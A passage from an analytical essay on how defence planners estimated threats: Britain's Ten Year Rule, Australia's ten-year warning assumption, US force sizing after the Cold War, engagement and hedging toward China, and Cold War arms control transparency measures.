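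Copeland is also explaining why leaders choose war, while the Admiralty was estimating German shipbuilding. It based its figure of 17 on contracts, nickel and building times. In the papers Seligmann quotes, neither the volume of trade with Germany nor its prospects lowered the estimate. Lloyd George and Churchill did resist the higher figure, but mainly to defend the budget and their party's social programs.

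### How far one case can go

The British-German case shows that heavy trade is not enough to stop planners from assuming the worst about a rival. It does not show that trade has no effect, because nobody knows how large the fleets would have grown if the two countries had traded little. The case may also be atypical, since it is famous for ending in a world war and historians pay less attention to rivalries that trade helped to calm. Historians disagree about whether Britain was mainly reacting to Germany. Andreas Rose argues that Britain neglected its own responsibility for the balance of power and so made Europe less stable.

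A comparison with the United States helps a little. Britain bought more from the United States than from any other country, and the American battle fleet was also growing quickly. A strict two-power standard would have counted that fleet, but by 1909 British ministers had in practice stopped counting it, because the United States was far away and they thought a war with it almost unthinkable. Britain traded heavily with both the United States and Germany, so trade can't explain why the Admiralty planned against only the German fleet. Distance and Britain's judgment of each country's intentions explain it better, and the ministers were right about the Americans.

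## Britain's Ten Year Rule and other planning without an imminent enemy

After Germany's defeat, British ministers thought war with any great power was almost as unlikely as war with the United States had seemed ten years earlier. In August 1919 the cabinet told the army, navy and air force to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight "any great war during the next ten years" and would need no expeditionary force for one. The instruction became known as the Ten Year Rule.

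The Ten Year Rule worked through the yearly budget, for which each service sent the Treasury its estimates. Under the rule, a service could no longer easily defend a purchase by pointing to the risk of a great war in the 1920s. The Treasury also had a target, the government's forecast for a "normal year" of £60 million for the navy and £75 million for the army and air force together. In 1919–20, while it was still disbanding its wartime forces, Britain spent more than £600 million. *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts, 2012) starts from the normal-year forecast to reconstruct what people at the time expected Britain to spend.

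### From a fixed deadline to a moving one

The cabinet adopted the rule mainly to save money. Peden (2009) writes in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* that it was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer balance the budget. Annual interest on the national debt had risen from about £20 million in 1913 to more than £300 million for most of the 1920s, according to Duncan Weldon's *The fourth arm of defence* in Engelsberg Ideas. Three days after the decision, Prime Minister David Lloyd George surveyed "the trade and industrial position of this country" in Parliament (Hansard, 1919). He argued that the state had to pay interest and pensions and could not sensibly cut education, so only armaments offered large savings. Churchill, then in charge of both the army and the air force, supported the rule.

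At first the ten years had a fixed end. In March 1923 the prime minister confirmed that they still ran from 1919 (Hansard 1923). In February 1924, when about five and a half years remained, Ramsay MacDonald, the first Labour prime minister, said that his government had not had occasion to revise the instruction (Hansard 1924).

In July 1928 Churchill, by then chancellor, persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers met the service chiefs, to recommend rewording the rule. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* records that the services would now assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that this could leave Britain "nine and a half years away from preparedness". The committee was supposed to review the assumption every year, and any department could challenge it, but otherwise the ten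 years restarted each day.

A naval base might need six years to build. Under the 1919 wording, work had to start by 1923 for the base to be ready in 1929. Under the 1928 wording, an official planning the base in 1928 could wait until 1932 to start, and one planning it in 1930 could wait until 1934. The starting date was always four years away, and only a project that took longer than ten years could become urgent.

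Japan began to seize Manchuria in September 1931 and attacked Shanghai the following January. In response, the chiefs of staff, who headed the three services, pressed for an end to the rule, and the cabinet dropped it on March 23, 1932. Britain was in the depth of the Depression, so the cabinet would probably have kept the rule if money alone had determined it. The Treasury still controlled the budget, however. Ministers added that dropping the rule did not justify higher spending "without regard to the very serious financial and economic situation", and Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor, expected defense spending to rise by only about 10 percent by 1935.

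Spending changed little at each step, according to Crafts's figures. Those marked "about" are what Britain actually spent, adjusted for prices in the same way he adjusted that year's budget estimate.

| Financial year | Defense spending | At 1938 prices | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | £189.5 million | about £136 million | The services still resist the Treasury's target |
| 1922–23 | £111.0 million | £96.5 million | Ministers make deep cuts |
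| 1928–29 | £113.5 million | about £107 million | The rule begins to renew itself |
| 1931–32 | £107.3 million | £115.1 million | The cabinet drops the rule in March |
| 1932–33 | £103.0 million | £113.5 million | First full year without it |
| 1934–35 | £113.9 million | about £125 million | The cabinet agrees to repair the worst gaps |
| 1938–39 | £382.5 million | about £383 million | Last full year before the war |

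### How the services worked around it

After Stanley Baldwin became prime minister in May 1923, the navy and the air force used the rule's fixed deadline to argue that they had to be fully ready for a great war by 1929. The government accepted this and approved 52 air squadrons for home defense and 30 cruisers. The historian John Ferris (1987), in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*, considers this the largest British rearmament program between the wars before 1936. Baldwin then lost an election, and his successor, Ramsay MacDonald, let only part of the program begin. In 1925 the cabinet, again under Baldwin, accepted the Treasury's interpretation of the rule as a reason to wait rather than a timetable for rearming.

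The services had also found new rivals to measure themselves against. The air force's 52 squadrons were a response to France, a recent ally that had the only large bomber force within reach of Britain. The navy chose Japan, which had been Britain's formal ally until the early 1920s. Under its "one-power standard", the British fleet had to be able to match any other fleet, wherever that fleet was. According to the first chapter, *Introductory*, of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production, this meant having about 12 battleships and battlecruisers, five aircraft carriers and 46 cruisers available for the Far East. The existing fleet met the standard on paper, although many of its ships were old.

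Maurer (2012) describes the quarrel that followed between the Admiralty and Churchill. Japan had begun building cruisers with eight-inch guns, which outclassed every British cruiser, and the Admiralty said it needed at least 70 cruisers to protect the empire. Its planners argued partly from what the Japanese fleet could do. But they also forecast Japan's intentions, predicting that a growing population would drive it to seize land and raw materials. They didn't expect trade to restrain Japan, and thought its growing economy was paying for the fleet.

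Churchill replied that Britain had 43 cruisers under ten years old and Japan had 20, so Britain could build new ones at half the speed the navy wanted. He told Baldwin that he did not believe there was "the slightest chance" of war with Japan in their lifetime. He also wanted to cut income tax, and the Treasury thought the Admiralty's plans might push the navy's budget to £90 million a year. The Foreign Office had no such interest in the budget, but it agreed with him that war was unlikely. One of its officials wrote that starting a war would be "national harakiri" for Japan, and others warned that building warships to counter Japan would provoke it.

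Japan attacked in December 1941. Churchill had been badly wrong about the chance of war but surprisingly accurate about its course. He had predicted that Japan would strike only when another great power already threatened Britain, and that the United States would probably end up on Britain's side. He wanted to wait and then outbuild Japan, because British yards were the fastest in the world. The plan depended on keeping the yards busy, but by 1935, after years of depression in the industry, British shipbuilding employed about half as many workers as it had in the early 1920s.

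The Air Ministry did more to protect its suppliers. It divided its few orders among some 16 firms so that each could keep its designers and factory, although one of them, Westland, tried making steel beer barrels to survive. The army had fewer options because the 1919 instruction had specifically ruled out an expeditionary force.

### Whether the rule weakened Britain

Postan blames the rule directly. He says governments assumed peace and let the forces run down. Britain spent an average of about £23 million a year on arms and warlike stores in the decade to 1933, of which the army received about £2 million. In 1936 the army classed 304 of its 375 tanks as obsolete. Britain had at least four major private arms firms in 1913 but only one by 1934. In April 1931 the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, also blamed the rule, along with the demand for economy, for leaving the fleet unable to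 protect British trade in a war. Field was seeking money, but Postan's figures suggest that the problem was real.

Ferris disputes the first half of this account, finding that the rule had little effect on the services' policies before 1924 and that the Treasury could not yet dictate to them in the early 1920s. Silverman (1971), in *The Ten Year Rule*, had described Churchill as enforcing the rule in those years. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, dates the Treasury's victory to 1925–26.

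The spending figures largely support him. Adjusted for prices, spending was lowest in 1922–23, before the Treasury had won. Those cuts followed a report by a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes, and the Washington naval treaty of 1922 saved more by canceling battleships. The rule was relevant even then, since the committee's report cited it. But after 1928, when the rule was at its strictest, spending rose slightly in real terms because prices were falling. Crafts adjusts using retail prices, which are a rough guide to the cost of a cruiser, so the rise may mean little, but there is no sign of a collapse.

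Any harm the rule did after 1925 came mostly from preventing increases in spending. Baldwin's program of 1923 would have added about £35 million a year from 1926–27. Over the six years until the cabinet dropped the rule, that comes to £210 million, or about nine years of arms purchases at Britain's actual rate. This is an upper limit, because no government of the period seemed willing to pay so much. Much of the money would also have bought biplanes and other weapons that were obsolete by 1939, though the factories that made them would have been more useful.

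The rule was a more accurate forecast than its reputation suggests. The original version was correct, since no great war came before 1929. The self-renewing version was correct until September 1929, ten years before Britain declared war on Germany, and wrong for its last two and a half years. Britain still had seven and a half years to prepare when the cabinet dropped it.

Britain used the first of those years poorly. In 1934 the service chiefs and senior officials asked for £77 million over five years to repair the worst gaps, but the cabinet cut this to £57 million. In his next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, Postan reports that financial limits held back all three services until the autumn of 1938. Ministers had abandoned the Ten Year Rule in 1932, so it can't explain those limits. The Treasury now justified the same control by arguing that Britain could beat Germany only in a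 long war and had to protect its finances to survive one.

Peden attributes the cuts before 1932 to economic trouble and the absence of pressing dangers, and warns that it may be unfair to judge the 1920s by what happened later. He and Ferris make the stronger case about money. Postan's account remains convincing on industry, because rebuilding a lost arms firm and training its workers takes a government far longer than approving the money.

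### Australia's ten years of warning

Australian planners also used a ten-year figure, but as an estimate of how long a major threat would take to develop. In 1986 Paul Dibb's review of defense capabilities for the government concluded that no neighboring country could mount a major attack on Australia, and that building the forces to do so would take a neighbor at least ten years and a great deal of outside help. Australia would see the ships, aircraft and bases appear, and could expand its own forces in the meantime. Until such a buildup began, it needed forces that could deal with raids, which might come with little notice, and enough skilled people and equipment to expand from.

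The British rule was a forecast that nobody would start a great war, while the Australian assumption was an estimate of how long a rival would need before it could fight one. The Australian assumption therefore fits the capabilities doctrine and didn't depend on the neighbors staying friendly. It did depend on the government noticing a buildup and then spending money in response, and Britain's conduct after 1932 suggests that the spending is harder than the noticing.

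In its July 2020 Defence Strategic Update, the Australian government dropped the assumption that it would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. China had spent two decades building a large modern navy and long-range missiles, so the years needed to build such forces no longer gave Australia warning. China would only need to change its policy and move the forces into place, which can take much less time. The government did not predict an attack, but it said that Australia could no longer count on timely warning of one.

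Australia dropped its assumption of ten years' warning in 2020, even though China was by far its largest trading partner. The pandemic had put Australia in recession, so it gave up the assumption in hard times, as Britain had. Unlike the British cabinet, the Australian government immediately announced a large spending plan, about A$270 billion over the next decade for military equipment and other capabilities. It had promised in 2016 to raise defense spending to 2 percent of national income, so spending had begun to rise before the official assumption changed.

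### American force planning after the Soviet collapse

For four decades the Pentagon decided how much force it needed largely by looking at the Soviet Union. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019) describes how planners in the 1990s no longer had that standard and faced a wider range of threats and missions. In 1991 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was "running out of demons" and had only the rulers of North Korea and Cuba left.

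The United States cut its active-duty force from about two million people in 1990 to about 1.4 million by the end of the decade. A defense industry newsletter had predicted that the budget would fall to $150 billion by 1996, but in 1997 the defense secretary expected to keep it at about $250 billion, or 77 percent of the 1991 level. The Pentagon justified this spending mainly by the need to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. Its 1993 and 1997 reviews used Korea and the Persian Gulf as examples, though its official position was that the next enemy could be anyone.

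Conetta and Knight called the supporters of this approach "uncertainty hawks". One of them, the RAND analyst James Winnefeld, wanted to free planners from the "tyranny of scenario plausibility" and have them consider wars with no believable path from current events. RAND analysts had considered civil wars in Russia and Algeria, and even a confrontation with Germany. Conetta and Knight objected that planners who prepare for anything with a probability above zero are demanding absolute security, which no budget can buy. They also thought that planners overestimated other countries' ability to obtain advanced weapons. In their view, the country "labors to outdistance its own shadow" if planners assume that anyone might soon have whatever the United States has just invented, because each American advance then becomes a reason for the next.

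Planners were not always careful with known enemies either. North Korea had almost 4,000 tanks and more than 700 combat aircraft. A 1995 Brookings study adjusted for quality with a method the Pentagon itself used, and found these forces equivalent to fewer than 4.5 American heavy divisions and 2.5 fighter wings. After subtracting South Korea's forces, the North's advantage was about one and a third divisions and as many wings. The 1993 review had called for sending 3.5 divisions, 14 wings and 100 bombers. Some of the difference is reasonable, because commanders want more than parity and the plan was to win quickly. But 14 wings was ten times the gap, which is a large margin when the count of the North's forces was already generous.

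Mazarr and colleagues distinguish planning that starts from threats or needed capabilities from planning that starts from the forces and budget a country already has. They think real planning always mixes the two. In December 1997 the National Defense Panel, an independent group that reviewed the Pentagon's plans, suspected that the two-war standard had become a way of justifying existing forces. If so, uncertainty about the future made that justification easier to sustain, because it doesn't decline the way a known enemy can. North Korea and Iraq were growing weaker, which was an argument for cuts, but a force built to meet uncertainty has no obvious point at which to shrink.

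The planners could fairly say they had been right to expect surprises. Few people in 1997 expected a war in Afghanistan, and by 2003 the United States was fighting there and in Iraq at once. But both wars became long struggles against insurgents, and the tank divisions and fighter wings meant for Korea and the Gulf were poorly suited to them. Having forces for two wars helped somewhat, but less than it would have if planners had prepared for wars like these. Mazarr and colleagues later recommended that planners explore many more scenarios in rough form. This fits Conetta and Knight's view of "wild card" scenarios, as long as planners don't buy forces for each one.

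### Money, missing rivals and old habits

Losing their main enemy allowed Britain and the United States to make cuts, but most of their planners worked as before, looking for the next most dangerous force and measuring themselves against it. The Admiralty settled on Japan within a few years of Germany's defeat, and the Pentagon settled on Iraq and North Korea even faster.

Britain probably restrained its armed services much more than the United States did because its finances were weaker. In the late 1920s, it spent more than two and a half times as much on debt interest as on defense. The United States also wanted to reduce its deficit in the 1990s, but it was under much less strain and could afford to keep most of its forces. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries also had different allies and commitments.

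Australia is the only case here in which defense planners themselves accepted a long period of calm. The country's remoteness helped, as did the planners' ability to check their assumption by watching what neighboring countries built.

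## American engagement with China and military hedging against it

While the Pentagon was sizing its forces for wars in Korea and the Persian Gulf, it also had to decide how to treat China, which was neither an ally nor an enemy and was growing rich quickly. Under a policy they called engagement, presidents of both parties opened the American market to China and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2001. At the same time, they kept forces and alliances ready in Asia in case China turned hostile, which officials later called hedging.

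### How officials described the two policies

The Department of Defense's *United States Security Strategy for the East Asia-Pacific Region* (1995) combined engagement with China with a military hedge against it. The Pentagon wanted to "engage China" and support its integration into the international community, but it also stopped withdrawing troops from the region. According to the Department of Defense's *East Asian Strategy Report 1998* (1998), American forces there had fallen from about 135,000 in 1990 to about 100,000 in 1994, and earlier plans had anticipated further cuts. The Pentagon now promised to keep about 100,000 troops there for the foreseeable future. China was only part of the reason. North Korea was the most immediate danger, and the Pentagon also wanted to keep any hostile power from controlling Asia's wealth and technology.

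At this stage officials talked mostly about integrating China. Joseph Nye, whose Pentagon office had written the 1995 strategy, thought nothing was more important than making China a responsible member of the international system. Robert Zoellick, a former State Department official, agreed. Kagan (1997), an early critic of engagement, quoted both men as examples of a comfortable consensus in Washington.

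Zoellick was deputy secretary of state by September 2005, when he gave the best-known speech on the policy, *Whither China* (Zoellick, 2005). He argued that thirty years of drawing China into the world had succeeded, and that China should now become a "responsible stakeholder", a country that helps sustain the system it has benefited from. He also argued that China differed from the Soviet Union because it wasn't spreading a radical anti-American ideology and its leaders believed their success depended on ties with the modern world.

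In the same speech Zoellick explained why the United States would hedge anyway. He said that nobody could be sure how China would use its power, and that although many countries hoped for a peaceful rise, "none will bet their future on it". He asked China to explain its defense spending, intentions, doctrine and exercises. He thus assumed that China could reduce uncertainty about its intentions by being more open, whereas Rosato thinks great powers can never be confident about one another's intentions.

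The Pentagon turned the idea into military plans five months later in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*. It judged that China had "the greatest potential to compete militarily with the United States" of any major or emerging power. It still wanted China as an economic partner, but also wanted "prudent hedges" in case cooperation failed to prevent a conflict. These included long-range strike weapons, stealth, undersea warfare, a wider spread of bases, and sensors and missile defenses shared with allies. The United States also built what the Rising Powers Initiative calls "quasi-alliance" partnerships with countries such as Singapore and India.

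### Medeiros on hedging by both sides

Evan Medeiros, then an analyst at RAND and later President Obama's adviser on Asia, pointed out in 2005 that China was hedging too. Each government was promoting trade and dialogue with the other while modernizing its own forces and seeking military ties with other Asian states. Neither talked openly about the military side. Leaders kept calling the relationship cooperative, while policymakers and analysts in both countries worried about the other's intentions.

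In *Strategic hedging and the future of Asia-pacific stability*, Medeiros warned that hedging could push the United States and China into open rivalry unless they managed it carefully, because the regional order was changing at the same time. He did not think hedging explained every American or Chinese move in Asia.

In *China on the March* (2007), Ashton Carter, a future defense secretary, and William Perry, who had signed the 1995 strategy as defense secretary, supported hedging against China. But they warned that hedging is "contagious", because each military's preparations for the worst look to the other like the behavior it is hedging against. They wanted to limit this effect by keeping up contacts between the two militaries and by not forming an alliance to encircle China.

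### Trade and military planning in the same years

US Census Bureau figures for goods traded with China show how fast engagement grew. The table lists them alongside China's announced defense budget, converted at market exchange rates. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | US-China goods trade | China's announced defense budget | American military planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $57 billion | about $8 billion | The Pentagon stops cutting its forces in Asia |
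| 2000 | $116 billion | about $15 billion | It publishes the first of its current series of China reports |
| 2005 | $285 billion | about $30 billion | It prepares the review that calls for "prudent hedges" |
| 2018 | $659 billion | about $175 billion | Its new strategy puts competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism |
| 2025 | about $415 billion | about $246 billion | It plans to deny China control of the western Pacific |

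Trade between the United States and China grew more than elevenfold between 1995 and 2018, while American planners paid more attention to China as a possible enemy. As with Britain and Germany before 1914, planners didn't lower their estimates as trade increased, though this doesn't prove that trade had no calming effect.

Trade had also become a grievance by 2005. Zoellick complained of a $162 billion bilateral deficit and widespread theft of American designs, and warned that China could not take its access to the American market for granted. American companies that had supported engagement in the 1990s now had mixed feelings about it.

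### How Chinese wealth became a military estimate

The Pentagon wrote in 1995 that "rapid growth in China's material strength" had made China more important to Asian security. China's published defense budget had doubled in five years, an increase of about 40 percent after inflation. The Pentagon added that much of this growth was from a low base and that China was replacing obsolete equipment. China's leaders tried to reassure others by calling their buildup defensive and in proportion to their economic growth. But the economy was growing by more than 9 percent a year, and a buildup that kept pace would be very large within two decades.

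The next table shows how much larger a country's military budget becomes after 20 years of steady growth.

| Economic growth per year | Military share of the economy stays the same | Military share doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 7 percent | 3.9 times | 7.7 times |
| 9 percent | 5.6 times | 11.2 times |

In its 2002 report on China, the Pentagon forecast that Chinese military spending could rise three- to fourfold in real terms by 2020. That is growth of about 6 to 8 percent a year, roughly what would happen if the military's share of a fast-growing economy stayed about the same. The forecast was good. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that spending rose about fourfold or slightly more. The forecast depended only on steady economic growth and no unusual budget decisions by China's leaders, so it didn't require guessing what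 they thought they needed, as the forecasts of Soviet missiles had.

Carter and Perry likewise expected China to build up its military power "in parallel with its financial and political power", and thought this broadly consistent with being a responsible stakeholder. They tried to say what would go beyond it. Several of their warning signs can now be checked against the record:

| Warning sign in 2007 | What happened |
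|---|---|
| A crash increase in military spending at the expense of economic goals | It did not happen. SIPRI's estimates put spending at roughly 2 percent of the economy or less |
| An attempt to match the American nuclear arsenal | China went from about 200 warheads to just over 600, against about 3,700 in the American stockpile |
| Military bases abroad | China opened one in Djibouti in 2017 |
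| Much larger arms purchases from Russia | They did not happen. China now makes most of what it used to buy |

China's conduct was normal by the spending test, yet it still acquired a force that alarms its neighbors and the United States. The test looks for sacrifice, so it works poorly for a country growing so fast that it doesn't have to sacrifice anything. Carter and Perry had expected China to become a regional power but not a global one, and to add tens of nuclear warheads rather than hundreds.

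In 2006 the Pentagon presented China's use of its wealth as a choice, and hoped China would choose peaceful growth over "military threat and intimidation". In the preface to its 2025 report, the Department of War calls it "logical" that China's military power will keep growing toward a force with worldwide reach as the country gets richer. This wording makes a wealthy China with modest forces seem unlikely.

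That forecast is reasonable for China, whose announced defense budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in power, but it is a poor general rule, since Germany and Japan were rich in the 1990s and cut their forces. Wealth isn't a capability in the Joint Chiefs' sense until a government turns it into ships and missiles. In 1995 the United States still had years to respond, but China has since built much of the force.

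### The argument over what failed

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under Obama, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States had misjudged its power to change China. They wrote that trade and diplomacy had not opened China's economy or politics, and that American military strength had not stopped China from trying to displace the United States in Asia. They were therefore criticizing the expectations behind both engagement and military hedging, although the later debate was mostly about engagement. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of the United States, replied in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?* that Americans often think they can alter another country to their liking and are then frustrated. He thought Campbell and Ratner's advice to base policy on more realistic expectations was worth taking seriously.

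*The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Johnston, 2019) responds that critics judged engagement by a promise its supporters had hardly made. Johnston quotes Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, who said in 1997 that political progress in China would be "gradual, at best" and was not inevitable. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said that trade alone was not an adequate human rights policy. In Johnston's reading, officials expected trade to make Chinese society more diverse and more demanding. They thought political reform would also need outside pressure, but they applied little.

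Johnston then graded engagement by the areas Clinton had listed in 1997. He judged that China had come to support international rules more than before in five of them: security partnerships, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, and the environment. Human rights was the exception, with a serious decline under Xi that included the mass internment of Uyghurs. Johnston's evidence on trade was mixed. Tariffs had fallen a long way since the 1990s, but between 2014 and 2018 China raised barriers in ten service industries, mostly by small amounts, and lowered them in eight.

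Johnston is right that few officials promised democracy on a schedule, but political change mattered more to the security argument than he allows. The Pentagon's 1995 strategy states that security and economic growth make democracy more likely, and that democracies are unlikely to fight one another. Zoellick said in 2005 that closed politics could not be a permanent feature of Chinese society, and the 2006 review expressed hope for "political liberalization". Clinton said of the growth of liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable", which Johnston interprets as a remark about pressure from society. Officials may not have counted on China becoming democratic, but the hope that it would was part of their case that a richer China would be safe to live with.

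Others defend engagement on similar grounds. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* argues that policymakers understood the Communist Party's determination to keep power better than critics claim. MacroPolo (2019) concluded from a study of Clinton-era sources that engagement had successes and was not an "abject failure". *Twenty Years' Crisis* finds that administrations also defended trade with China on grounds of national power, so it is misleading to blame a naive faith in interdependence. The military hedge supports these accounts, because a government sure that engagement would work would not have needed one.

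Johnston's grades measure how far China takes part in international institutions, so they don't settle whether engagement made China less dangerous, which is the question a military planner would ask. A country can join arms control agreements, cut its tariffs and still build a navy that could keep American ships away from Taiwan.

A rough calculation shows how much engagement had to lower the chance of Chinese hostility to offset the military growth that trade made possible. Suppose that trade with the United States raised China's economic growth from 7 to 9 percent a year for 20 years. By the earlier table, China's military budget would then be about 45 percent larger than it would have been at 7 percent growth. If the danger to the United States is the chance that China turns hostile multiplied by the size of its forces, engagement had to reduce that chance by almost a third, for example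 from 30 percent to just under 21 percent, to leave the United States as safe as it would have been without the extra growth.

Nobody knows whether it did. The calculation also leaves out what Americans gained from the trade. If the United States had refused to trade, Europe and Japan would probably have taken much of the business, and China might have grown almost as fast. Critics often assume that trying to contain China earlier would have left the United States better off today. Johnston objects that they haven't considered other equally plausible histories. A poorer China might, for example, have turned hostile sooner.

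### Whether hedging fed the rivalry

Carl Conetta, whose criticism of 1990s planning is discussed earlier, thought the danger of hedging was already visible when he wrote *The Near Enemy and the Far* (2006). He wrote that the Pentagon's review had put America "on a collision course with China".

The timing of China's buildup doesn't fit a simple version of this argument. China's military budget rose by about 40 percent in real terms in the early 1990s, while American forces in Asia fell by a quarter. After 1996 the budget grew by more than 10 percent a year in real terms, except in 2003, while American troop numbers in the region stayed fairly steady. The United States was preoccupied with Iraq and Afghanistan during much of the 2000s. Carter and Perry complained that spending on current operations and personnel was reducing the money available for weapons that would matter against China.

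Chinese officers, however, were watching the capabilities of American forces as well as their numbers. The 1991 war against Iraq showed them how effective American precision weapons had become. In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. According to the Pentagon, China's modernization accelerated from the mid-to-late 1990s because its leaders wanted military options against Taiwan. Many of the weapons China bought, such as quiet submarines and anti-ship missiles, were suited to keeping American carriers away.

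Carter and Perry thought China would have built a stronger military even on the best of terms with Washington, because it wanted a larger role in the world and measured itself against Japan, Russia and India. But they saw an arms race over Taiwan, where American preparations to defend the island and Chinese preparations to coerce it were direct responses to each other. The United States could have avoided that contest only by giving up its readiness to defend Taiwan, so hedging probably intensified the rivalry there more than elsewhere.

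Hedging can also do harm gradually, by changing what a rival believes. Suppose a Chinese planner thinks it equally likely that Washington is merely hedging or has already decided to hold China down. Suppose also that a hedging government would buy a given long-range weapon 70 percent of the time, and a hostile one 90 percent of the time. One purchase raises the planner's estimate that Washington is hostile only from 50 to 56 percent. Five such purchases raise it to 78 percent if he treats each as separate evidence. That would be a mistake, because all five may come from one cautious policy, but planners who expect the worst are likely to make it.

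Chinese leaders seem to believe that the United States wants to contain their country. The Department of War reports that Beijing sees a bipartisan consensus in Washington for containing China's rise, and that it denounces American export controls and trade barriers. It is hard to say how much of that belief comes from American hedging, because Medeiros, in Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*, describes China as already in a "defensive crouch" during the 1990s and 2000s, when engagement was at its height. Still, *What Went Wrong* (2020) questions the view that the rivalry was inevitable, a view that implies no mistake by either government could have mattered.

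### Current American strategy

In 2017, the first Trump administration formally rejected the assumption that including rivals in global commerce would make them benign, writing that it had mostly failed to do so. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the White House wrote that three decades of assumptions about opening American markets to China had been mistaken, and that China had instead become "rich and powerful". It called for fairer, more balanced trade, limited to non-sensitive goods, and for enough military strength to deter a war over Taiwan.

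The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 ranks deterring China second, after defending the American homeland. It calls for a defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, strong enough to make aggression fail. Neither strategy aims to change China's government. The Department of War writes that the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China, and promises more contact between the two militaries. American policy still combines cooperation with military readiness, but officials no longer expect cooperation to change China.

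Trade was the main instrument of American engagement with China in the 1990s, and the United States now also uses it to hedge. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing military uses. In 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly reached 145 percent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars and weapons. Medeiros told Foreign Press that he had come to see this as more than an exchange of tariffs, because the two governments were negotiating the boundaries of a long-term strategic competition.

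Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in October 2025, under which the United States lowered some tariffs and China suspended its newest rare earth controls. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and the administration turned to other laws to replace them. Washington has both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. In January 2026, after years of blocking chips of that grade, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The measures against smuggled and rented chips followed ten months later.

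American officials disagree about whether selling chips to China or restricting sales is the better hedge. Those who favor sales argue that they will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents say the chips will train models the PLA can use. Under Copeland's theory, repeated threats to cut off supplies would weaken whatever peaceful effect that dependence has, because Chinese leaders would expect to lose the chips anyway. Chinese leaders have already responded by spending heavily on domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

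## Whether arms control transparency changed worst-case planning

In 2005 Zoellick hoped that China would ease American suspicion by explaining its defense spending and doctrine. Since the 1970s Washington and Moscow had relied on firmer arrangements called transparency measures, such as agreed data exchanges, inspections and overflights, that let each see the other's forces.

Arms control transparency might give planners better information and narrow their estimates, so that they still prepare for the worst plausible case, but that case is milder. Or it might change how cautiously they plan, leading them to trust a rival's stated intentions or stop adding a safety margin. Either change could lead to smaller forces, so falling budgets can't show which one happened. How planners respond when the information stops is a better clue, because they should go back to a larger margin if only their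 estimates had narrowed.

At first, American planners had almost no information about Soviet forces. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs available for use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons at that time. Estimates of when the Soviets could attack usually gave a date one and a half to two years away, and the date kept moving later.

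### What each measure let a rival see

Soviet leaders' objections to inspectors on their territory held up arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) got around the problem in 1972 by having each government check the other from outside its borders, mainly by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them.

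Satellites had already settled the missile gap dispute, so SALT added little new information. It did protect satellite surveillance, which either side could have obstructed by camouflaging sites or blinding the cameras. But a photograph often can't show what a building is for. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the SALT treaty on missile defense did not allow one. Some Pentagon officials suspected it was the start of a nationwide missile defense. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 found the site unfinished and poorly built, and doubted that the radar could guide such a system. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

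Inspectors first arrived under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and by then assembled a legal intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. They could examine any vehicle leaving the factory that was large enough to carry an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

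Later treaties covered tanks and aircraft in Europe (the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, or CFE) and long-range nuclear weapons (START and New START). The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory.

| Measure | When it operated | What it opened to view | What it left hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT promises about satellites | From 1972 | Silos, submarines in port, large radars | Accuracy, and the number of warheads inside a missile |
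| INF inspections | 1988–2001 | Missile destruction, declared bases, one factory gate in each country | Missiles at undeclared sites |
| CFE data exchange | From 1992; Russia stopped taking part in 2007 | Yearly lists of tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters, which inspectors could check | Equipment east of the Urals |
| START inspections | 1994–2009 | Twelve kinds of inspection, and data from missile flight tests | Warheads in storage |
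| Open Skies flights | From 2002; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 | Any part of a member's territory, in images that showed objects about 30 centimeters across | Anything indoors |
| New START | 2011–2020 for inspections, to 2023 for data | Up to 18 inspections a year, data twice a year, and notices when weapons moved | Warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons |

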